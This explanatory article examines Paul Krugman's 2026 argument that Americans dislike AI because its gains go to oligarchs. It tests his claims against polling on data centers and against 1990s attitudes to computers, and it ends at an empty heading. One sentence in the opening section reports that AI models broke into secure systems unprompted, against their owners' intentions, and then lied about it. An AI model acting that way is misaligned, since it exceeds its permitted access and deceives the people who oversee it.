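# Paul Krugman's Argument That Americans Hate AI Because It Does Nothing for Them

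## What Krugman argued

Paul Krugman is an American economist who won the 2008 Nobel memorial prize in economics for his work on international trade and wrote a column for the *New York Times* from 2000 to 2024. In *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*, he introduces himself as a professor at the City University of New York and the author of an independent newsletter, which he publishes on Substack. In his September 30, 2026 newsletter column, *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, he tries to explain why most Americans want AI development to slow down or stop. Part of his answer is that companies are spending enormous sums on AI while ordinary people get very little in return.

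Much of Krugman's argument concerns data centers, which are buildings full of computers that store data and run software, including AI models. AI companies need them both to train models and to run them. Training a model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training data well, which takes many thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. After that, every question a user types takes more computing. Models trained with more computing have generally been more capable, so the companies compete partly by building more data centers. The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, a handful of very large companies such as Google and Microsoft.

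Krugman cites projections by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, of spending on the AI buildout, which includes data centers, their computers and their power supply. If the projections are right, the buildout will be by far the biggest boom in capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as buildings and machines) in American history, much larger than even the railroad boom after the Civil War. Krugman adds that most of this money has not been spent yet, though investment in information technology is already a larger share of the economy than it was during the tech boom of the 1990s.

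### The September 30 column

Krugman begins by saying that Americans "really, really hate AI". He writes that this feeling started as NIMBYism (from "not in my back yard"), opposition to a project because it is nearby, and broadened into severe doubts about the technology as a whole. As evidence, he cites a new *Wall Street Journal* poll in which only 28 percent of respondents wanted AI to move full speed ahead.

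Americans' hostility to AI puzzles Krugman. He remembers the "giddy optimism" of the 1990s and thinks Americans like new technology. He says they are not Luddites, a term that comes from the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. If Americans don't dislike technology in general, something about AI or the people behind it must explain their reaction.

Krugman accepts several other explanations for Americans' hostility to AI before giving his own. The most obvious is that the AI industry itself tells the public almost daily that AI will destroy the human race, or at least everyone's job. He thinks some of this fear is justified, because models have shown that they can break into supposedly secure systems, unprompted and against their owners' intentions, and then lie to people about it, which he calls "truly shocking". He also suspects that companies use these warnings to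 sell themselves to investors, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. In his view, the race to artificial general intelligence (a system that could match people across the whole range of intellectual work) was a way to extract vast riches from Wall Street. He expects the Chinese strategy of building modest, cheap models to be more successful.

Krugman argues that President Donald Trump is another of these causes, because an unpopular president's enthusiasm for AI probably taints it. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, called Trump perhaps the industry's biggest booster. In the *Journal* poll, only 7 percent trusted Trump's leadership in regulating AI.

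Krugman's main joke is about Trump's renaming of AI. On September 22, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported that Trump wanted to drop the "A" from "AI". A week later, after a White House summit with technology executives, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. The instruction covers websites, reports and policy documents and does not change existing laws, according to Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

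The label is an odd choice, because AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far outstrips human beings at nearly everything, which is the subject of the gravest warnings about AI. The order applies the name to the whole field. Krugman instead criticizes Trump for believing that the public's antipathy is a marketing problem that a new label will solve. Reporting from the same week fits that reading. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, described the label as part of an effort by the president and leading technology executives to shift the narrative. The label has not caught on so far. Two months after the order, EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026) carried an analysis by CNN's Harry Enten, who found that Google searches for "artificial intelligence" outnumbered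 those for the new term in all 50 states. Search volume is a poor measure of whether people like AI, but Enten also cited polling that put approval of Trump's handling of it at 30 percent.

The column takes its title from the next cause, which Krugman calls "more prosaic" than the fear of extinction. He describes AI as a technology "of, by and for oligarchs", with hardly any of the benefits reaching regular Americans. The phrase adapts Abraham Lincoln's "of the people, by the people, for the people", and an oligarch here is someone rich enough to buy political power. Krugman had been writing about oligarchs for months, and in a July column he asked how an existing oligarchy would push AI's potential in destructive directions. On that view, wealth was already concentrated when AI arrived, and a very small group was in a position to take most of the proceeds.

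The supporting evidence in the September column is economic, and there are four pieces of it:

- Data centers employ few people once they are running, and employment in the official statistical category that includes them (along with other activities) has fallen since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.
- Nonresidential construction, meaning building work other than housing, has been roughly flat under Trump, although so large a boom ought to have pushed it up.
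- About two-thirds of the cost of a large AI campus goes on computers and related systems, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, and Krugman adds that the country imports most of that hardware.
- The spending has played a major role in raising interest rates, a point that Krugman had argued at length in a primer three days earlier.

Krugman argues that AI investment creates few American jobs even in the short run, during construction, so politicians can't defend it as they usually defend policies that enrich a few, by saying it creates jobs. "Never before in history", he writes, have corporations spent so much "to create so few jobs." If the money goes mainly into imported machines, a historic investment boom can add few jobs for Americans, while people who borrow for a house or a small business still face higher interest rates.

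Near the end, Krugman says he expects AI's unpopularity to matter in elections, though he concedes that so much is going wrong for the Republicans that it is hard to single out one issue. He points to an article by the conservative writer Christopher Caldwell on the unpopularity of data centers.

### What he had said in June

The title includes the words "one more reason" because Krugman had already given five in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* in June 2026, and he described those five as reinforcing one another. He began that earlier piece with students at the University of Arizona, who in May had booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, for talking about AI in a commencement speech. It was at least the third such incident in two weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Eric Schmidt booed during commencement speech over AI remarks* (2026).

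Krugman's June list began with the industry's own warnings. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had warned in 2025 that within one to five years AI might eliminate half of the office jobs open to beginners and raise the unemployment rate to as much as 20 percent. Krugman argued that companies talked this way for money, because it dazzled investors and made other businesses adopt AI for fear of falling behind. He wrote that the companies noticed only later that the public was listening too.

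Next he argued that people feel AI is being forced on them. Employers press workers to use it, partly because financial markets reward companies that adopt it quickly, and Google put AI into its search engine without offering a way to opt out. His third reason was that data centers are a visible reminder of the land, electricity and water AI uses and the local pollution it causes. He cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center in their neighborhood and 14 percent said they would support one.

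Krugman's fourth reason was that Americans had already lost their goodwill toward technology companies by 2022, before the AI boom. In 2015, 71 percent had told the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, that these companies had a positive effect on the country. He blamed the change on the harm done by social media and on "enshittification", the writer Cory Doctorow's word for the way online products get worse as their owners squeeze more money out of users. His last reason was that the public links AI with the oligarchs who promote it and expects it to concentrate wealth further.

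Krugman had already written about the oligarchs before September, when he added an economic case. His June column was mostly about perception. In it he wrote that people see AI, "for good reason", as a machine for making the rich richer. In September he tried to supply that reason with figures on employment, construction and the cost of data centers. He also took the danger more seriously. In June he treated the industry's warnings almost entirely as a financial strategy that had backfired, but by September he was telling readers they should be afraid because of what the models had proved able to do to computer systems.

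The September column omits Krugman's June points that workers and consumers feel pushed into using AI and that products are getting worse. These were the parts of his argument that dealt with people's own experience of the technology. The later column alone therefore gives a narrower account of the hostility than Krugman holds, and it would be unfair to judge him as if he thought a shortage of construction jobs explained all of it.

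### Three claims that need separate tests

The September column runs together three claims that could be true or false independently of one another.

**Ordinary Americans gain little from AI.** Krugman's claim is about the economy, and he puts it more strongly in the title ("does nothing") than in the text ("hardly any of the benefits"). His evidence is all about jobs and money, and leaves out what people get from using AI, such as help drafting a letter, an answer to a medical question or an hour saved at work. In June he acknowledged that many people use chatbots by choice, for convenience or to get more done, but he did not count this as a benefit to weigh against the drawbacks. This is the largest gap in his argument, and the main published response, *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026), addresses it directly. Noah Smith, an economics writer with a Substack newsletter,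 says that Krugman underestimates the jobs and has "basically ignored" the benefits to public finances, the wider economy and consumers.

By October 18, Krugman had made the claim stronger. *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026) argues that the AI boom will slow wage growth and could conceivably lower wages. That would leave workers worse off than they would have been without the boom, which is much harder to prove than that they gain little from it.

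Krugman argues that Americans are hostile to AI partly because it brings them no benefits, but his column offers almost no evidence about what people think. The poll result he relies on records how fast people want AI to move, not why. Few people follow monthly construction spending, so his explanation holds only if they noticed the lack of benefits in some other way and blame AI for it. That is plausible. In May, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) listed lost jobs, higher electricity rates and the further enrichment of the wealthy among people's worries. But fear of losing a job is different from disappointment that a data center did not create one, and only that disappointment is part of Krugman's new argument in September.

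Krugman's own figures from 2015 are a problem for his argument. Most consumer electronics were imported then and the technology companies' founders were already enormously rich, yet 71 percent of the public thought well of those companies. Either people have since become less tolerant of this arrangement, or they felt at the time that they benefited from it as users. If the second is right, the column leaves out the benefits that matter most for public opinion.

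**The hostility began as local opposition to data centers.** Krugman makes this claim in passing. In August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) gave a similar history, in which scattered NIMBYism was growing into a national movement across both parties. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) likewise found that opinion on data centers had swung from cautiously optimistic to largely negative, over electricity rates, water use and jobs. But both accounts describe opposition to data centers spreading from place to place. Krugman's claim also requires that people who objected to data centers came to object to AI itself.

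In February, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) wrote that skeptics of data centers were worried about local impacts and not about AI. If he was right at the time, opposition to data centers and hostility to AI may have merged since, as Krugman's sentence implies, or they may have grown at the same time among different people. Krugman's June column is also hard to reconcile with his own later account. It put data centers third on a list of causes that began with the industry's predictions of mass unemployment and included a loss of trust in technology companies that was complete by 2022. Neither of those other causes depends on a data center being built nearby.

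## What opinion surveys show about the hostility and its causes

Surveys from 2026 confirm that most Americans are wary of AI, but they don't fit Krugman's account of how that wariness began. Concern about AI jumped in 2023, at least two years before most people objected to having a data center nearby. And people who oppose data centers talk much more about water, electricity and bills than about jobs that never came.

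### How hostile Americans are

Krugman interprets the *Wall Street Journal*'s September poll as showing the most opposition to AI possible. He writes that everyone outside the 28 percent who chose full speed ahead wants AI slowed down or stopped, temporarily or permanently. Taken literally, this means that 72 percent want AI slowed or stopped and that nobody was undecided or content with the present speed.

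Another September poll, which offered a middle answer, gives a slightly lower figure. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said "too quickly". So Krugman is right about the majority, though it is probably nearer two-thirds than three-quarters.

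Wanting AI to slow down is a milder position than hating it. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) described a Fox News poll from the previous December in which eight in ten voters chose a careful approach and two in ten chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

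Questions about AI's overall value also get mixed answers. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken from February 27 to March 3 and reported by The Washington Times (2026), 46 percent had a negative view of AI and 26 percent a favorable one. That is a poor rating, but more than a quarter of voters held neither view. The phrase "really, really hate" describes some of the public well but overstates the typical respondent's hostility.

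Krugman also cites the *Journal*'s finding that only 7 percent trust Trump's leadership in regulating AI. That is not his approval rating on AI, which other polls put much higher, though still low. In the AP-NORC survey, 31 percent approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, found that 19 percent approved of his AI policy and 52 percent disapproved. A gap this wide usually comes from differences in the questions. For example, Trump would get a much smaller share if people had to pick the one leader they trusted most than if they only had to approve or disapprove.

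His opponents have not gained much from this. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job.

People are more hostile to nearby data centers than to AI itself. Gallup first asked about local AI data centers in March 2026, and *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans opposed building one in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has not exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

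Other pollsters find different levels of opposition, partly because they ask in different ways. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports on a University of Pennsylvania survey that let people say they neither supported nor opposed a local data center, and a quarter chose that answer. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) describes a poll that asked about a data center within three miles of home, and only 41 percent objected. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia, used wording close to Gallup's and got a similar result.

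Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, has the longest run of comparable figures. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026) and TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) give its results for May and August. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports an earlier survey by researchers at Harvard and MIT.

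| Poll | Dates | Sample | Opposed to a data center nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | Voters | 42% |
| Harvard-MIT, in Axios | November 2025 | 1,000 people | 32% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Adult citizens | 49% |
| Gallup | March 2–18, 2026 | Adults | 71% |
| Heatmap | May 15–28, 2026 | 4,118 registered voters | 71% |
| National Security Institute | June 2026 | 3,200 adults | 65% |
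| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% |
| Washington Examiner | July 2026 | Adults, within three miles | 41% |
| Heatmap, in TechRadar | August 2026 | 2,045 registered voters | 75% |

Comparisons are safest between surveys by the same pollster, and every pollster here that asked more than once found opposition to data centers rising. It rose in both parties but faster among Democrats. Between January and July, according to the Washington Examiner, opposition to a data center within three miles rose from 33 to 53 percent among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and from 26 to 33 percent among Trump voters. Where people live makes less difference than their party. Gallup found opposition at 76 percent in the Midwest, 75 in the South, 68 in the East and 63 in the West, with no meaningful difference between cities and the countryside.

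### Which came first

Krugman puts opposition to local data centers first and doubts about AI second. The best test of this order is a question the Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. It has stayed within two points of that since, and was 52 percent again in June 2026.

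The jump in concern about AI came soon after the release of ChatGPT, but opposition to data centers grew much later. In August 2025, voters in Heatmap's poll still slightly favored having a data center near where they lived, by 44 percent to 42 percent. In a later Heatmap poll, opponents led by 24 points. In the Harvard-MIT survey of November 2025, supporters outnumbered opponents by about 40 percent to 32 percent. By then, half the country had been more concerned than excited about AI for over two years.

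For the public as a whole, Krugman has the order backwards. He could reply that he meant the organized opposition, which did start with towns fighting particular buildings. He could also say that doubts about AI have become more severe but not more common. Pew's question would not detect that, because a person who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and is frightened now would give the same answer both times.

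Some evidence supports the second reply. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) shows that the share expecting AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. This does not match Pew's flat trend, but it leaves open the possibility that attitudes worsened recently, at the same time as the data center fights.

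The only survey that tracked opinion of both data centers and AI over the same months found no sign that hostility to one was spreading to the other. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between the spring and summer of 2026. The share expecting AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years was 42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer, which was not a statistically significant change. Two-thirds said both times that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Four months may be too short for resentment of data centers to turn into resentment of AI. Still, if the effect Krugman describes were strong, the steepest rise in data center opposition that Annenberg has measured should have moved opinion of AI a little.

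### Local grievance or protest against AI

Yglesias argued in February that people oppose data centers for local reasons. An article in Vox argued nearly the opposite, that people fight data centers because they have no way to fight AI itself. An ordinary person cannot vote on whether a company trains a new model, but can turn up at a zoning meeting.

Some polling supports the view that the hostility is about the local effects of data centers. In May, Global Strategy Group's *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) reported "serious NIMBY concerns", but also found that people were receptive to a local data center if it ran on wind and solar power. People who objected mainly to AI would have little reason to care where the electricity came from.

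The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that people who use AI heavily are about as likely to oppose data centers as people who never use it, although the heavy users think much better of the technology. If dislike of AI were behind the protests, heavy users should be noticeably less likely to oppose data centers.

The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes the best evidence for the other side, a randomized survey that compared data centers with landfills, distribution warehouses and nuclear power plants. The researchers concluded that people judge the other facilities by their own advantages and drawbacks, but respond to a proposed data center by judging the whole AI industry. Random assignment matters here because it makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the facility they are asked about.

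Several pollsters, using weaker methods, have also concluded that opposition to data centers partly reflects concern about AI itself. *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centers built, covers an August survey of 2,007 adults. In it, 56 percent of people planning to vote Democratic and 44 percent of those planning to vote Republican would rather leave land undeveloped than put a data center on it. Seb Wride of Public First, which ran the poll, said the opposition reflected "growing concern about AI in general" as well as worry over water and energy. In June, Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), reporting on a poll of 6,872 registered voters, called the buildings a physical symbol of wider anxiety about AI. These interpretations come from people who had seen the data, but a simple poll can't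 show whether people object to data centers as a symbol of AI or as a nuisance in their own right.

The experiment and the Annenberg result can be reconciled. A person can use a chatbot every day and distrust the company that makes it, just as many people use social media and think badly of its owners. Opposition to the industry would then be as common among users as among everyone else. Timing may also explain some of the disagreement. The Harvard-MIT researchers did their fieldwork in November 2025, when people still ranked data centers among ordinary industrial projects, below car factories and online retailers' warehouses but well above petrochemical plants, which only 23 percent supported. The Virginia researchers began theirs in June 2026, and by then opinion may have moved away from what Yglesias described, even if he was right about the winter.

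That would reverse the order of Krugman's two parts. Concern about AI was already widespread in 2023 but had no obvious outlet. Data centers then arrived in large numbers, with local problems of their own, and became that outlet.

### The reasons people give

In April, Gallup asked people to explain their views of a local data center in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent naming energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned quality-of-life concerns such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Worries about AI itself were less common than any of these.

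People who favor a data center gave different answers. Two-thirds cited economic benefits, and 55 percent mentioned jobs specifically. The National Security Institute found the same contrast in its June survey, where supporters most often used the words "jobs", "community" and "future" and opponents used "water", "resources" and "environment".

This is awkward for the argument Krugman added in September, in which data centers are unpopular partly because they employ so few people. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas* (2026) has the most direct test. In January 25 percent of adults thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs and 15 percent thought they were mostly bad. On local tax revenue, good beat bad by 23 percent to 12. The public's complaints were elsewhere:

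- 39 percent thought data centers mostly bad for the environment, and 4 percent mostly good.
- 38 percent thought them mostly bad for home energy costs, and 6 percent mostly good.
- 30 percent thought them mostly bad for the quality of life nearby, and 6 percent mostly good.

At the start of the year, more Americans believed that data centers helped local employment than believed they hurt it. Many had no opinion or had not heard of data centers.

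A weaker version of Krugman's claim holds up fairly well against this evidence. People seldom volunteer the absence of a benefit as a reason for opposing something. Someone who expects no jobs or tax revenue from a data center will talk about the noise and the electricity bill, but may oppose it because no benefit offsets those drawbacks. Gallup's findings fit this explanation, since most supporters expect an economic gain. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), a June survey of 1,000 people asked to imagine a data center proposed near them, also fits. In that survey, 59 percent said they would think about higher energy or water prices and 50 percent about harm to the environment, but only 27 percent about jobs and 27 percent about tax revenue.

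Focus groups gave similar results. *What's in It for Me?*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, found that most participants who supported data centers considered them a "necessary evil". They did not want one in their own community but thought it might bring some construction work or tax revenue. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026) describes research that attributed opposition to data centers more to concerns about AI, large technology companies and economic fairness than to living near one. Of these surveys, this one comes closest to Krugman's complaint about oligarchs.

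Many voters do accept that data centers have some benefits. In July Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters to choose among three statements, according to ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026). Forty-two percent agreed that data centers bring benefits but need stronger rules, 14 percent that they bring important benefits and deserve support, and 29 percent that the costs outweigh the benefits. ARI, which campaigns for AI regulation, adds the first and third groups to get 71 percent for stronger rules or limits. It would be equally valid to add the first two and get 56 percent who believe data centers bring benefits.

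Opinions about AI itself have different causes from opinions about data centers, and jobs matter more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life and subtracted the share expecting harm from the share expecting good. Medical research scored plus 41, the only positive result. Privacy and data security scored lowest, at minus 63, followed by children's safety online at minus 50 and employment at minus 46. These answers show that people expect AI to hurt them, which is different from the claim in Krugman's title that it does nothing for them. In the NBC poll reported by The Washington Times, 57 percent of voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34 percent thought the reverse, but large perceived drawbacks could produce that result as easily as small perceived benefits.

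### Whether benefits would change minds

The survey figures on people's reasons cannot establish what caused the hostility. A person who already dislikes data centers, perhaps out of distrust for technology companies, will tend to believe that they raise bills, drain rivers and employ nobody. Each belief will then correlate with opposition in a poll, even if changing that belief would leave the person just as opposed. People are also poor judges of their own motives, and may give a pollster the reason they heard most recently.

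In the Harvard-MIT survey, people who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*. About half of that link disappeared when the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere accounted for respondents' beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Beliefs about the community's quality of life were twice as important as beliefs about electricity prices, Axios reported. This adjustment can only account for factors the survey asked about.

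Researchers can get around this with an experiment, telling randomly chosen groups of people that a data center would bring jobs, tax revenue, or lower bills, and then comparing the groups' support. The National Security Institute has run a similar experiment, with four randomly assigned conditions and questions before and after, to see which investments by developers the public would prefer. Its overview of the project gives no figures for the effect.

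Pollsters have more often tried a cheaper method, which is to attach a condition to a data center and see whether people like it better. They usually do:

- AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that opposition among 1,007 likely voters fell from 57 to 38 percent once the project came with AI safety rules.
- Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) found voters in favor by 25 points if clean energy powered the data centers.
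- The Rainey Center tested a "Ratepayer Pledge" on electricity costs and found that the people who became more supportive outnumbered those who became less so by 22 points. For upgrades to the electricity grid the margin was 33 points.

It is suspicious that the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, found that safety rules increase support, and that Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, found the same for clean energy. Both may be right, since almost any pleasant addition might soften a respondent who has heard nothing else good about the project. But then the size of the change is weak evidence of what people were upset about. Asking people whether an argument makes them more supportive provides even weaker evidence, because it measures whether they like the argument. And Third Way got a much cooler response when it described data centers that would use no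 water and pass no electricity costs on to households, with only 43 percent wanting them in their state and 41 percent still opposed.

Most of these conditions also remove a harm. Krugman's argument is about missing benefits, and there is less evidence about those. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that the most appealing benefits were well-paid union jobs, local growth and tax revenue. It also found that people preferred, by 40 points, building data centers with protections for consumers and the environment over an approach that only tried to slow or stop construction.

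Krugman also names Trump's influence on opinion as a cause. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes a *Politico* poll in which views of data centers shifted when the project was associated with Trump. That shift alone doesn't show that he makes AI less popular overall, because his name could lower support in one party and raise it by as much or more in the other.

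In June the National Security Institute asked survey respondents who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate, paid to all residents, would win their support. The median answer was $10,000. In a county of median size, that would total about $240 million, which is small compared with a campus costing several billion, but half of the non-supporters would still want more. The price also rose with income, to a median of $50,000 in households earning over $150,000. Hypothetical prices are unreliable, since respondents lose nothing by naming a high one. Most people's opposition did have a price, as Krugman's argument would predict, but 22 percent of non-supporters would accept only a payment above $1 million.

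## How the mood compares with the 1990s and with other countries

Krugman is right that Americans welcomed the technology boom of the 1990s, but surveys from that decade offer little evidence that they were optimistic because they shared in the gains. Americans liked computers just as much in 1994, before the boom had raised most people's pay, and at the height of the boom most Americans told pollsters that it had done little for them. The clearest difference from today is that few people then expected computers to take their jobs.

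### What Americans thought of computers and the internet

In November and December 1999, National Public Radio, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard's Kennedy School surveyed 1,506 adults about technology. *Whom to Protect And How* (Altman, Benson and colleagues, 2001) reports that more than eight in ten thought computers were making life better for Americans, and 9 percent thought they were making it worse. The figures for the internet were 68 percent and 14 percent. Seventy-eight percent thought software makers served consumers well, a slightly better rating than banks or hospitals got.

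Other surveys from those years had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters* reports that in a 1999 poll on the century's inventions, 87 percent called the computer a change for the better and 69 percent said the same of the internet. The Heldrich Center's *Nothing But Net* (2000), a survey of American workers by Rutgers and the University of Connecticut, found that 76 percent thought new information technology was good for the economy.

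Krugman calls this optimism "giddy", and *Enthusiasm and Concern* (Winner, 2000) likewise described "giddy excitement about technology" in the media and in everyday conversation. Poll answers were more measured. In the 1999 survey, 56 percent called the loss of privacy a major problem with computers or the internet, and 58 percent said computers had led people to spend less time with family and friends. Forty-five percent thought access to computers widened the gap between the haves and the have-nots, while only 11 percent thought it narrowed it. In 1995, only 14 percent of Americans went online, and *Technology in the American Household* (Times Mirror Center, 1995) reported that few of those who did thought it essential.

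So people in the 1990s already had several of the complaints that they now make about AI, and approved of computers anyway.

Poll questions from the 1990s don't closely match today's. Pew usually asked then, "How do you feel about computers and technology", and people could say they liked them, disliked them or had mixed feelings. For AI, Pew asks whether people are more concerned than excited. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot but worries about where the technology is going would probably give a positive answer to the first question and a worried one to the second. In 1999, pollsters also asked people to look back on inventions they knew well, while they often ask for predictions about AI. Interviewers also used to poll people by telephone, and people tend to be more positive with a live interviewer than on an online form.

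Gallup has the best series with constant wording, though it starts only in August 2001, after the dot-com crash. In Gallup's *Computers and the Internet*, the share with a positive view of the computer industry was 67 percent in 2001, 59 percent in 2025 and 48 percent in August 2026, the lowest Gallup has recorded. Positive views of the internet industry have fallen much less overall, from 44 percent in 2001 to 40 percent now, with a high of 60 percent in 2015.

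The computer industry's 11-point fall in one year is useful evidence for Krugman because it suggests that attitudes have worsened recently, even though Pew's measure of concern about AI has stayed flat. The fall also came in an industry that Americans had liked for decades, though Gallup's figures can't show that AI caused it.

### Whether people were optimistic because they were gaining

The late 1990s were good years for American workers, including the worst paid. *The State of Working America 2000-01*, from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, shows that hourly pay rose faster than prices for low, middle and high earners after 1995. Before that, low-wage men's hourly pay had been falling 0.9 percent a year after inflation. Unemployment averaged 4.2 percent in 1999.

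EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* gives comparable figures for recent years at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the wages that 10, 50 and 90 percent of workers earn less than. The cutoff for the low-wage group in the older report may be slightly different.

| Growth in hourly pay after inflation, per year | Low-wage | Middle-wage | High-wage |
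|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999, men | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 1995–1999, women | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 2019–2024, all workers | 2.4% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 2025, all workers | −0.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Pay has done worse during the AI boom than it did in the late 1990s. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, calculates that private-sector wages fell 0.4 percent after inflation in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the first fall since 2022. Unemployment was low in the late 1990s and has been low for most of the AI boom, so the two periods differ mainly in pay.

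The timing of pay growth doesn't fit Krugman's argument in either period, although the comparison appears to support him because Americans liked technology when their pay was rising and dislike it now that pay is stalling. Concern about AI jumped in 2023, at the end of several years in which the lowest-paid workers had done unusually well. Their pay grew 15.3 percent after inflation between 2019 and 2024, according to EPI's *Lowest-paid workers have seen historically fast real wage growth since 2019*. Wages kept ahead of prices over the next three years, but the share of people more concerned than excited about AI hardly moved.

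The 1990s provide a better test, because Pew asked about liking computers both before and during the boom. Pew Research Center's *1998 Technology Survey* lists the results:

- In February 1994, 65 percent liked computers and technology and 5 percent disliked them. A month later, 24 percent of Americans were satisfied with the way things were going in the country.
- In November 1998, 61 percent liked computers and technology and 6 percent disliked them. By then 46 percent were satisfied with the state of the country, and earlier that year the figure had reached 59 percent.

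Satisfaction with the country roughly doubled, but opinion of computers did not change. The people Pew interviewed in 1994 had little reason to be happy with the economy. According to EPI's *High-end wages grew twice as fast as low- and middle-wages since 1979*, the typical worker's hourly pay that year was slightly below its 1979 level after inflation, and pay at the 10th percentile was nearly 14 percent below. Trust in government was also low, with only 21 percent trusting Washington to do the right thing always or most of the time.

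Even at the peak of the boom, many people felt left out. Conlin (1999), in *Hey, What About Us?*, reported on a Harris poll for *Business Week* in which most respondents said the productivity boom had not raised their own incomes, and 75 percent thought the benefits of the "new economy" were unevenly distributed. Share ownership was somewhat narrower than it is now. Although 48 percent of Americans had some stake in the stock market, only 21 percent held shares outside a retirement fund. A few months later, *'New Economy' Deepens the Wealth Divide* (Los Angeles Times, 2000) described a Harris poll in which four in five said the new economy had improved their lives only a little or not at all.

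Krugman says nearly the same thing about AI, but the people who said it then lived in a country that liked computers. EPI estimated that the industries producing information technology accounted for only about 7.5 percent of new jobs in the 1990s. Most workers who gained from the boom did so indirectly. New technology helped raise productivity, and years of low unemployment gave workers the bargaining power to get some of the gains as pay.

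The Harris polls asked about the new economy as a whole, so people who resented its millionaires could still have liked their home computers. Among people who had one, according to Winner, 64 percent said it had made their lives better and 2 percent said worse. This suggests that people judged computers largely by what they got out of using them. But people did not have to benefit personally to approve of new technology. In the Heldrich Center survey, only 46 percent of workers earning less than $40,000 said the computer had changed their lives for the better, compared with 66 percent of those earning more. Yet 81 percent of the lower-paid group thought new technology was good for the economy, compared with 68 percent of the higher-paid group.

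### What people were afraid of

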